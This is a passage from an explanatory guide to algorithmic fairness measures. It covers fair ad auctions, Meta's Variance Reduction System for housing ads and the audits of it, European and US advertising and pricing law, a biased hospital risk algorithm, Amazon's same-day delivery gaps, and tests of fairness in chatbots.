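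Their fairness condition is that if every advertiser bids similar amounts for two users, each advertisement must have a similar chance of being shown to either user. One way to meet it is to make the chances proportional to the bids. Ann would then see the furniture advertisement 51% of the time and Beth 49%. But low bidders win too often when there are many of them. If one advertiser bids 10 and nine others bid 3, the top bidder wins only 27% of the time, and the average value of the advertisement shown falls from 10 to 4.9.

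In Chawla and Jagadeesan's solution, the auction starts by giving each of the ten advertisements a 100% chance, which is 900 points too many in total. It then removes the excess. In one version, each advertisement loses points in proportion to 1 divided by its bid, so the top bidder loses 29 points and keeps a 71% chance, while the others keep about 3% each. The average value is now 8.0. This version always preserves at least three-quarters of the highest possible value. On data from Yahoo's search advertising auctions, the method preserved over 90% for a wide range of settings and up to 98% in some cases.

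A platform can use this auction without knowing anyone's race or agreeing on a similarity metric, because the auction infers similarity from the bids. That is a considerable practical advantage, but the guarantee then holds only if the advertisers bid fairly. If the casino bids five times as much for people in one group, the ads shown will reflect that difference, so someone has to audit the advertisers separately. The auction also preserves value to advertisers, not necessarily to the people who see the ads. Ann and Beth would now see a similar number of casino advertisements, whether or not that is good for either of them.

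INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* reports that a fairness rule requiring equal exposure to advertisements about economic opportunities can increase a platform's revenue, because advertisers can no longer avoid competing with each other by focusing on different groups.

### Does ordinary marketing need a group measure at all?

One can reasonably argue that a firm that obeys the law needs no group measure for its ordinary marketing. Missing a coupon costs a customer very little, and anyone who dislikes a shop's prices can go elsewhere. Special rules already cover advertisements for jobs, housing and credit, where the stakes are higher. To calculate most of these measures, a shop would have to collect or guess its customers' race, and many customers would object to that more than to a gap between groups in who gets coupons.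 If the shop equalizes the wrong quantity, it may also take coupons from people who would have used them.

Research on how people judge targeting gives this view some support. In one experiment, 490 black participants read a fictional article about Toyota's advertising plans, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Half read that the advertisements would run in media popular with black audiences, and half that they would run in general media. The first group rated the plan's fairness at 6.06 on average, compared with 7.11 in the second, even though the first plan would probably have reached more black viewers. Columbia Business School reports that people think worse of an advertiser when it targets them by a trait that has little to do with the product or that they can't change. Comparing how many people in each group saw the advertisement would not capture this objection.

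But some ordinary commercial decisions do more harm than not offering someone a coupon. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes how Amazon chose where to offer free same-day delivery. Amazon gave priority to areas with many Prime members, and left out mostly black neighbourhoods even when it served every area around them. Residents of such neighbourhoods often have few places to buy fresh food, so the service would have been particularly useful to them.

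They also describe how the office supplies chain Staples adjusted its online prices according to how close a customer lived to a competitor's shop. People with low incomes often lived further from competitors, so they paid more. This weakens the argument that customers can go elsewhere, because Staples charged more where customers had fewer alternatives. Its algorithm could produce this gap without any information about income.

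These cases show that "marketing" is too broad a category to exempt. A gap deserves more attention when people lose more by it, so unequal access to a delivery service that sells food matters more than unequal access to a coffee discount. The useful measure also differs from case to case. Amazon could have compared the share of residents in each group who had access to the service. At Staples, every visitor to the website saw an offer, so comparing selection rates would have shown no gap. Comparing the average price paid by customers at different income levels would have revealed the problem.

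## When does the law set a measure for advertising and pricing?

Civil rights law covers advertisements for jobs, housing and credit. For US housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, it led to a formula with numerical thresholds. Other rules on advertising and pricing don't set such thresholds, and several only ban an input or require a notice. Amazon's delivery map and Staples's prices didn't have to meet any legal limit on gaps between groups.

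| Rule | What it covers | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2019 settlement with civil rights groups | Targeting of US housing, job and credit advertisements | Bans inputs |
| Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department | Delivery of US housing advertisements | Limits a gap, with numerical thresholds |
| European equality law, as two national bodies applied it in 2025 | Delivery of job advertisements | Requires a justification for a gap, with no threshold |
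| EU Digital Services Act | Targeting on online platforms | Bans inputs |
| US credit rule on discouragement, as amended in 2026 | What lenders say to possible borrowers | Bans certain statements |
| US civil rights law on contracts | Prices | Bans an input (race) |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Prices based on personal data | Requires disclosure |
| EU consumer law | Personalized prices online | Requires disclosure |

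### How delivery skews an open audience

An employer that targets an ad at every adult in a city can still reach mostly men because of how the platform delivers it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes. The platform predicts who will find an ad relevant, and its predictions may follow stereotypes. Advertisers compete harder for some groups, which makes those groups more expensive to reach. Groups also differ in how often they respond to a given kind of ad.

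Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) studied the first cause in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs, with the same target audience and budget, so that only the content differed. The users who saw advertisements for lumber jobs were about 90% male and 72% white. Those who saw advertisements for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw advertisements for taxi companies were about 75% black. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences in which black and white users lived in different regions, and inferred race from the region.

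Users' clicks could not explain all of this skew. In another test, the researchers made the pictures almost transparent, so people saw a blank space but Facebook's software could still read the image. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that the software had classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

The second cause can produce a gap without any stereotype. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, open to both sexes. It reached over 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely than men to click. Other advertisers value young women highly as an audience, so showing them an advertisement costs more. An algorithm that tries to get the most from a fixed budget will therefore show it to more men.

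A gap in who sees a job advertisement could also reflect a gap in who is qualified, and employers may lawfully consider qualifications. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) found a way to rule out this explanation without measuring anyone's qualifications. They advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies with different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery driver jobs at Domino's, a pizza chain whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, a grocery service with many more women.

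Facebook showed the Instacart advertisement to a larger share of women than the other advertisement in the pair, although delivery based only on qualifications should have given both a similar mix of men and women. Facebook also skewed delivery of the other two pairs, for software engineers and sales staff, in line with who already did those jobs. The researchers found no significant skew on LinkedIn. Their test resembles conditional statistical parity because it compares delivery while holding qualifications constant.

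### From banned inputs to a limited gap

The first legal response was to ban inputs. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude black users and others. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups, Facebook removed targeting options that describe protected groups. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products must now include all genders and, generally, everyone aged 18 and over.

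These bans do not control delivery, and they did not fully fix targeting. Facebook replaced a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers with a version that left out protected traits. But independent researchers found that the new version's audiences were still skewed, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

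In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, for both disparate treatment and disparate impact in housing advertising. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled at once, so no court decided whether skewed delivery breaks the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required it to build a system to reduce gaps in delivery by sex and estimated race. Meta named the system the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and chose to use it for job and credit advertisements as well.

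### What the system compares

The VRS compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The baseline is each group's share of all the impressions this audience received in that time, where an impression is one showing of one advertisement. The measure is

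variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the baseline − group's share of this advertisement's impressions|

Suppose women account for half of the baseline but 60% of a housing advertisement's impressions. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%, which is roughly the share of impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

Meta corrects a gap by changing bids. In its auctions, an advertisement's value is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user responds, plus a quality score. Say a landlord bids $5 for a click, the quality score is 0.02, and Meta estimates a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The advertisement is worth 0.17 for her and 0.12 for him. If the best rival advertisement is worth 0.15 for each of them, only she sees the landlord's. But if the VRS multiplies the landlord's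 bid for the man by 1.4, its value for him rises to 0.16 and he sees it too. The software that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's sex or race.

The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance must stay within 10% and within 5%, so not every advertisement has to pass. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as an independent reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions and combines results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June, and its October report of the same name.

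| | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met all of these targets, but Guidehouse calculated the results from totals Meta supplied and did not run test advertisements of its own. The racial figures also depend on estimates of race from surnames and postcodes. Meta counts a user as belonging to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%, and Guidehouse found that the results are sensitive to this cut-off.

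### A loose form of demographic parity

A variance of zero is a kind of demographic parity. Let H be the number of impressions of all advertisements that the eligible audience received, and I the number for this advertisement. Write H(g) and I(g) for group g's part of each. Zero variance means that for every group

I(g)/I = H(g)/H, and therefore I(g)/H(g) = I/H

Under the formula, the landlord's advertisement makes up the same proportion of the advertisements each group sees. The formula compares advertising slots instead of people, so heavy users count for more. If women see more advertisements than men, the average woman can see the landlord's advertisement more often than the average man, even with perfect compliance.

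The 10% threshold is also more lenient than it looks. If the baseline is 50% women and 50% men, delivery to 60% women and 40% men passes, although the adverse impact ratio is only 0.67. The 5% threshold allows 55% and 45%, a ratio of 0.82, which is close to the four-fifths rule. Smaller groups get much less protection from these thresholds. If black users are 10% of the baseline, an advertisement that reached none of them could have a variance of exactly 10% and pass.

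Like any form of demographic parity, the measure ignores differences in what people want. Suppose women and men each make up half of the baseline, and 20% of the women and 10% of the men are looking for a flat. A platform that showed the ad only to people who were looking would deliver two-thirds of the impressions to women. The variance would be 16.7%, so this accurate delivery would fail.

There is still a good case for parity here. Seeing an advertisement doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the landlord can check later whether an applicant can afford the rent. A lender that approves people who can't repay causes much more harm than a platform that shows a few extra people an advertisement they ignore. Meta also can't observe who is looking for a flat, so it infers this from past behaviour, which may reflect the advertisements people have already seen.

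Other omissions are harder to defend. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that the VRS checks only sex and race, not traits such as disability or national origin, and that it doesn't check combinations of sex and race. An advertisement that reached only white women and black men could therefore pass both checks. Ebadolahi also argues that the system should count people reached rather than impressions. If Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women get equal numbers of impressions.

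The targets count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. The 81% target for race therefore allows Meta to leave the largest 19% of advertisements uncorrected. Using a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues estimated that this would exempt 79% of all impressions from the limit. They did not show that Meta did this, and housing advertisements may vary less in size than political ones. A separate target for large campaigns would still close the gap in the rules.

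### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside, with 36 pairs of advertisements. In each pair, they labelled one copy as a housing advertisement, which switches on the VRS, and left the other unlabelled. Because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements, the researchers instead used advertisements for a hair product, golf, college courses, insurance and financial services. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, aimed at 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of black and white people and of men and women.

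In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5%. For sex, there was little to correct, because variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 cases. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the VRS. This assumes that the system meets its target on average, which weakens the result somewhat, but it is still good evidence that the VRS changes who sees an advertisement.

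However, advertisements with the VRS on average reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. For the hair product, which Facebook would otherwise show mostly to black women, both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement in four of six tests. Researchers call this levelling down. Nothing in the settlement prevents it, because the variance can fall to zero while total impressions also fall.

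The VRS had much less effect on job and credit ads, where Meta had adopted it voluntarily. With a housing label, 43 to 44% of the hair product's audience was black, compared with 55 to 60% with a job or credit label and 60 to 65% with no label. The comparison covers only one product and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets made a difference.

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They split the $20 equally between black women, black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. A landlord or employer couldn't do this on Facebook, because Meta has removed the necessary targeting options. Meta could do it for them, but openly dividing money by race would expose it to a disparate treatment claim. Under the Office of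 Legal Counsel's strict view of race-neutral changes, the VRS itself might be unlawful.

Advertisers have more freedom outside these categories. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google advertisements to promote a website for people starting businesses. Google showed them more often to users it had labelled male. The agency wanted an audience that was half women, like the state's population, so the researchers split the budget by sex. They also included users whose sex Google had not inferred, who are more likely to be poor or non-binary and whom ordinary targeting by sex would have excluded. This approach reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only men and women, each with a separate budget. The agency's goal was also a form of demographic parity, but it compared its audience with the state's residents, whereas Meta uses its own active users as the baseline.

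### After court oversight

The settlement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026 and does not require it to keep the VRS after that date. Public information on Meta's compliance had become sparse well before then. In January 2026, the Justice Department's page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) still listed its last update as 24 January 2025.

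Corpus and Koenecke, whose paper appeared around the time the oversight was due to end, describe the VRS as still in use. A September 2026 change log by ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' policies, showed that Meta still had special categories for housing, employment and financial advertisements. This suggests that the bans on inputs are still in place, but it doesn't show whether Meta still adjusts delivery or meets the old targets. Without the reviewer's reports, outsiders would have to run paired tests like those of Imana and colleagues to find out.

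### The Dutch and French decisions

Two European equality bodies considered whether skewed delivery is discrimination, a question the US settlement avoided. The campaign group Global Witness had bought job advertisements on Facebook without restricting them by sex, and found that Facebook delivered them along stereotypical lines, for example showing advertisements for mechanics mostly to men. Global Witness and women's rights groups took these results to the authorities.

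In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. It held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this. In October, France's Défenseur des droits also found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Neither decision is legally binding.

Both bodies treated a large difference between the men's and women's shares of the audience as evidence of discrimination, and then asked whether Meta could justify it. The decisions therefore use the comparison behind demographic parity, but they set no limit like Meta's 10% on how unequal the audience may be. The VRS makes it harder for Meta to argue that nothing can be done, especially as the system uses the sex users report in their profiles and doesn't have to estimate it.

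It is less clear whether the same reasoning would apply to advertisements for ordinary products. The EU directive on sex equality in goods and services excludes the content of advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act covers advertising in general, and forbids online platforms from targeting people by profiling them with sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health. But this ban only restricts the data used for targeting, does not include sex, and sets no limit on the gaps between groups that remain.

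### Advertisements for colleges

Meta's special categories don't include education, although a degree can matter as much as a job. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann extended their paired method to colleges. They found that Meta showed for-profit colleges' advertisements to audiences with a larger share of black users than the audiences for comparable public college advertisements. Some of the for-profit colleges had a history of misleading students.

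In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta over this kind of steering in the local court of Washington, D.C. The suit relies on the city's human rights and consumer protection laws, so it does not need the federal statutes on housing or credit. The human rights law also prohibits practices that have a discriminatory effect, so a claimant can start from a gap in ad delivery. Like the European rules, the law sets no formula or threshold.

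The alleged harm differs from that in most job cases because seeing advertisements for a bad college more often may leave black users worse off. The VRS formula would capture this greater exposure, since it counts a group's excess share as well as its shortfall, but it would treat good and bad colleges alike. If Meta showed both colleges' advertisements to every group in proportion, the steering would end, although many people would still see the bad college's offer.

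### What lenders may say and where they advertise

While housing advertisements gained a measure, US credit rules moved the other way. Regulation B bans discrimination against applicants and also forbids lenders to discourage people from applying for credit. Before 2026, the official commentary applied the rule on discouragement to "acts or practices" as well as words, so a regulator could object if a bank placed its branches and advertising only in mostly white areas.

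The amended rule covers only spoken or written words and images. According to Greenberg Traurig, the commentary now expressly excludes decisions about branch locations and about where a lender advertises. To violate the rule, a statement must be directed at applicants or possible applicants, and the lender must know, or have reason to know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected attribute. Under the commentary, encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging people outside that group.

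The rule bans a kind of message but does not limit differences in who sees an advertisement. A lender would still break it by announcing that it did not want customers from a certain ethnic group, but not merely because its online advertisements reached almost nobody in that group, even if it knew about the gap. In 2024 a federal appeals court had confirmed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects prospective applicants, in a case about a mortgage lender's allegedly racist remarks on its radio programmes. Courts may therefore disagree with parts of the narrower rule.

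Mortgage advertising also remains subject to the Fair Housing Act, and Meta's settlement covered mortgage advertisements as housing advertisements. For credit cards and car loans, the main federal check on unequal advertising is now the ban on disparate treatment, though Meta may also take voluntary steps.

### Personalized prices

US law provides even less basis for choosing a fairness measure for personalized prices. In 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* found that Staples's website offered the same stapler to one customer for $15.79 and to another, a few miles away, for $14.29. Federal civil rights law does not treat income or distance from a rival's shop as a protected attribute, so the higher prices in poorer areas did not alone give customers a discrimination claim.

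A federal civil rights law from 1866 forbids a shop to charge someone more because of their race. It bans race as an input to prices and requires proof of intent, so customers can't win just by showing that one racial group pays more on average. Some states also restrict pricing based on other traits. California, for example, bans businesses from charging men and women different prices for the same service. Separate rules govern prices in lending and insurance.

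New York requires disclosure instead. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, a business that uses an algorithm to set a price based on a consumer's personal data must display next to that price the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law exempts insurers and many financial companies, as well as discounts on existing subscriptions. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the notice violates businesses' freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month.

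Since 2022, EU law has required a similar notice when online sellers use automated decisions to personalize a price. It also forbids direct and indirect discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in the sale of goods and services. If a shop's location-based prices put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the shop would have to justify them. A customer who paid more only because they lived in a poor area would have no claim under these discrimination rules.

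A notice can help people decide whether to look elsewhere, but it doesn't show how their price compares with anyone else's. If Staples used the same pricing in New York today and the law applied to it, the customer who saw $15.79 and the customer who saw $14.29 would see the same notice. To find out whether prices differed by income, a regulator would need the prices shown to many customers and some information about their incomes, and the Act doesn't require businesses to publish either.

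## How does social context change what should be measured?

A firm that isn't legally required to use a particular fairness measure can borrow one from a field with more experience, such as lending. The formula will still work on the new data, but the result may mean something quite different. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this the portability trap, where a solution designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another.

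"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes a "portability trap", in which a tool designed for one social context can mislead or do harm when reused in another. The paper traces the trap partly to how programmers learn to work. Programmers value code they can reuse anywhere, and machine learning sorts problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default and who will be a bad employee are all yes/no classifications, so one tool seems to suit all three. Many researchers have treated fairness the same way, as a module they can attach to any classifier.

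With its strictest cut-off, the imaginary lender refuses 40% of the creditworthy applicants in group B and 20% of those in group A, so group B has good reason to complain. If the same figures came from a tool that predicts reoffending, and a positive prediction put a defendant in jail, the tool would jail 8.3% of the people in group B who would not reoffend and 25% of those in group A, so group A would have the stronger complaint.

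### What counts as context?

The most obvious part of the context is the consequences of each kind of error. Selbst and colleagues compare a program that screens job applications with a tool that informs bail decisions. An applicant whom the program wrongly rejects never gets an interview, while one it wrongly accepts takes a little of the employer's time. At a bail hearing, a false positive can keep someone in jail. People may weigh these errors differently, but they can't weigh them without knowing the setting.

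The alternatives open to people also matter. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 40% in group B. If there are three such banks and their mistakes are unrelated, a creditworthy applicant who tries all three has a 0.8% chance of being refused by every bank in group A and a 6.4% chance in group B. If all three banks use the same score, the chances stay at 20% and 40%. An audit of any one bank would give the same result in both cases.

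Past exclusion helps determine which groups to compare. A bank has little reason to compare approval rates for people with odd and even house numbers, because banks have never excluded people on that basis. Past exclusion also affects how far to trust the records. Friedler and colleagues describe two alternative assumptions, that the data are accurate or that the groups are really equal. Selbst and colleagues point out that each assumption holds in some settings and fails in others.

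Finally, someone has to act on the tool's output. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for group A but overrules ten release recommendations for group B, the court detains 30 people from A and 40 from B. An audit of the tool alone would miss this gap. Selbst and colleagues note that judges do not follow such scores consistently, so a developer can't guarantee a fair result without knowing how the judges behave.

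The four-fifths rule comes from employment law, but computer scientists turned it into a formula that they called "disparate impact". *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) describes this as "epistemic trespassing", in which experts in one field make judgments in another. A developer who relies on the formula alone may treat a low ratio as a final finding, but in employment law it is only the first step in a case.

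### A hospital programme that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so a commercial algorithm scores patients and the programme takes those with the highest scores. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

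The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Healthcare Dive puts the difference at $1,801 a year on average. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

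*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) reports that Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra care and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The second figure comes from a simulation, so it shows the size of the problem, not the result of running a new algorithm. According to NIHCM, a health research foundation, the researchers replaced patients just above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until the last patients admitted from each group were equally healthy.

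Several standard tests would have missed this problem. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so Black patients were about 12% of the total, but they were 17.7% of those selected. This made them already about one and a half times as likely as white patients to get extra care. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would have appeared disadvantaged, and much more so after the correction. Equal selection rates are a poor goal here because the groups were not equally sick.

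Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have helped either. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Even perfect predictions can hide the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital has 100 white and 100 Black patients. In each group, 20 people have five chronic illnesses, 20 have four, and the rest have fewer. Each illness costs $2,000 a year to treat in a white patient and $1,600 in a Black patient, because Black patients have poorer access to care. The programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000, and the predictions are exactly right.

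| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients selected | 40 | 20 |
| Share selected, among those who cost at least $8,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Share selected, among those who cost less | 0% | 0% |
| Share selected, among those with at least four illnesses | 100% | 50% |

The programme satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration when the outcome is cost, yet it turns away half of the Black patients who are ill enough to need help. Obermeyer and colleagues drew their evidence from a familiar comparison between people with the same score, changing only the outcome, from cost to illness.

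Unlike a court that has only arrest records, the hospital could look up a measure closer to what it cared about. But a count of chronic illnesses is also imperfect. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so the count may still understate how sick Black patients are. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the programmes are also meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and these are not always the sickest.

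A hospital can compare the outcomes a model might predict before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could do this with only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. AEquity compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions to find which outcome would produce the least bias. Such a method can only rank the outcomes it is given, so someone still has to include the right one.

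### Which comparison reveals Amazon's gap?

In 2016, Amazon's rule for same-day delivery favoured areas with many members of Prime, its paid subscription service. The rule did not mention race, but it left out predominantly Black districts. There was no prediction to check against an outcome, so an auditor could only compare access to the service, and the size of the gap in access depends on which people the auditor counts.

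An invented city has ten districts of 10,000 people each. Eight districts are 90% white and 10% Black, and two are the reverse. In seven of the mostly white districts, 30% of residents have Amazon Prime, and in the other three districts 10% do. Within each district, Black and white residents are equally likely to be members. Amazon delivers to any district where at least 20% of residents are members.

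| People compared | White people with access | Black people with access | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of districts with the same share of members | Same as Black residents | Same as white residents | 1.00 |
| Prime members | 94.5% | 52.5% | 0.56 |
| All residents | 85% | 27% | 0.32 |

The first comparison is a form of conditional statistical parity, and any firm that applies its own rule consistently will pass it. Using it means accepting the number of members as a good reason to serve one district and not another. The second is better, because members in every district pay for the service. But it leaves out people who never joined, some of whom may have decided against it because membership was worth less without fast delivery. In that case, Amazon's rule would help keep membership low in the districts it left out.

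Comparing all residents avoids this problem, but Amazon could object that some districts are expensive to reach. Distance can hardly explain the gaps in service that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, though, where Amazon served every neighbourhood around a mostly Black one. An auditor could therefore compare neighbouring districts that cost about the same to serve, then use the figures for all residents to show how many people the rule affected.

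### Should a chatbot give everyone the same answer?

A chatbot usually writes text rather than selecting people, so there may be no approval rate to compare. Researchers often change a name or a group in a request and check whether the answer changes. This test is based on the idea of counterfactual fairness, but it changes only the words, not everything else that would have been different in the person's life.

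*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports a large test of this kind at OpenAI. The researchers took 1.1 million real requests to ChatGPT, as well as public chats, and generated new answers while varying the user's stored name. Another language model compared pairs of answers, without information about which had gone to whom, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

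Chatbots vary their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fit it. Suppose someone asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 50%, then 30% of random pairs fit the stereotype (0.6 × 0.5) and 20% reverse it (0.4 × 0.5), for a net rate of 10%. If both get education projects half the time, the net rate is zero, although a quarter of the pairs still fit the stereotype.

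Across random English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested. The rate was above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but below 1% for every other model on each of the 66 tasks. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers. The results for race are less certain because the judging model's assessments agreed less closely with people's. The test can't detect bias that depends on how different groups write or what they ask about.

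Eloundou and colleagues allowed for harmless differences, but many tests do not. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. Yet some questions call for different answers for different groups. For example, the US military draft has applied to men and not women, and a shop that bans headwear may still have to allow a hijab.

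Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half of the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups and half require it to treat them alike. They calculated two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

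Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and wrongly favours one group in 200 of the 1,000 questions where it should treat them alike. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness, although it would look perfect on most of the older tests.

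In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. The two that did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognizing differences. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

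Four of the eight sets test facts, and the other four depend on values. One of the value-based sets includes a question about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans or white Americans as management analysts, and the answer marked correct is "Black Americans". Many people would disagree, and a US employer that gave Black applicants preference on that basis could face a disparate treatment claim. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute such answers, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. A low score on the value-based questions may therefore mean only that the model's answers reflect different values from the test's.

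### Can models learn when a difference matters?

*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has since tried to teach models to decide whether a question calls for recognizing group differences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, classified 88.6% of the questions as calling for it, when about half did. Training raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions where groups should be treated alike, on which accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%.

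The training also made some explanations worse. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, a model might correctly say yes but add that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues flagged such cases and trained the model on safer explanations, which reduced the number of bad explanations by 72.6%. But they took the flagged cases from the test questions, so that figure probably overstates how well the method works on new questions. On 280 separate real-world questions, the share of suitable answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

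Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models to decide whether a difference mattered before answering. Of the five ways of asking they compared, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

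But models often got the first step badly wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, decided that a difference mattered in 97% of the questions on recruitment and 11% of those on cultural appropriation, when the right figure was 50% for both. On two of the four tests, giving models the correct decision instead of the wrong one had little effect on their final answers. The difference awareness score also leaves out mistakes on questions that call for equal treatment, so a model can raise its score by making more distinctions. The experiment shows that how a question is put matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that models can reliably tell when groups should be treated differently.

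Both studies mostly measured choices from a short list, but most people ask chatbots for advice or text. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested free-form answers at Meta in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in race or gender, and sorted the pairs into three types: pairs that should get equivalent answers, pairs that need different answers, and pairs where either is acceptable.

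The Meta researchers then trained a small model with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores each answer and the small model learns to write answers that score well. The answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew, partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the request mentioned a man or a white person. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reinforcement learning made harmful stereotypes 3 to 12 times rarer. The results may differ because the Meta researchers started with a model fine-tuned only on conversations that mentioned no people, so there was little bias for reinforcement learning to remove.

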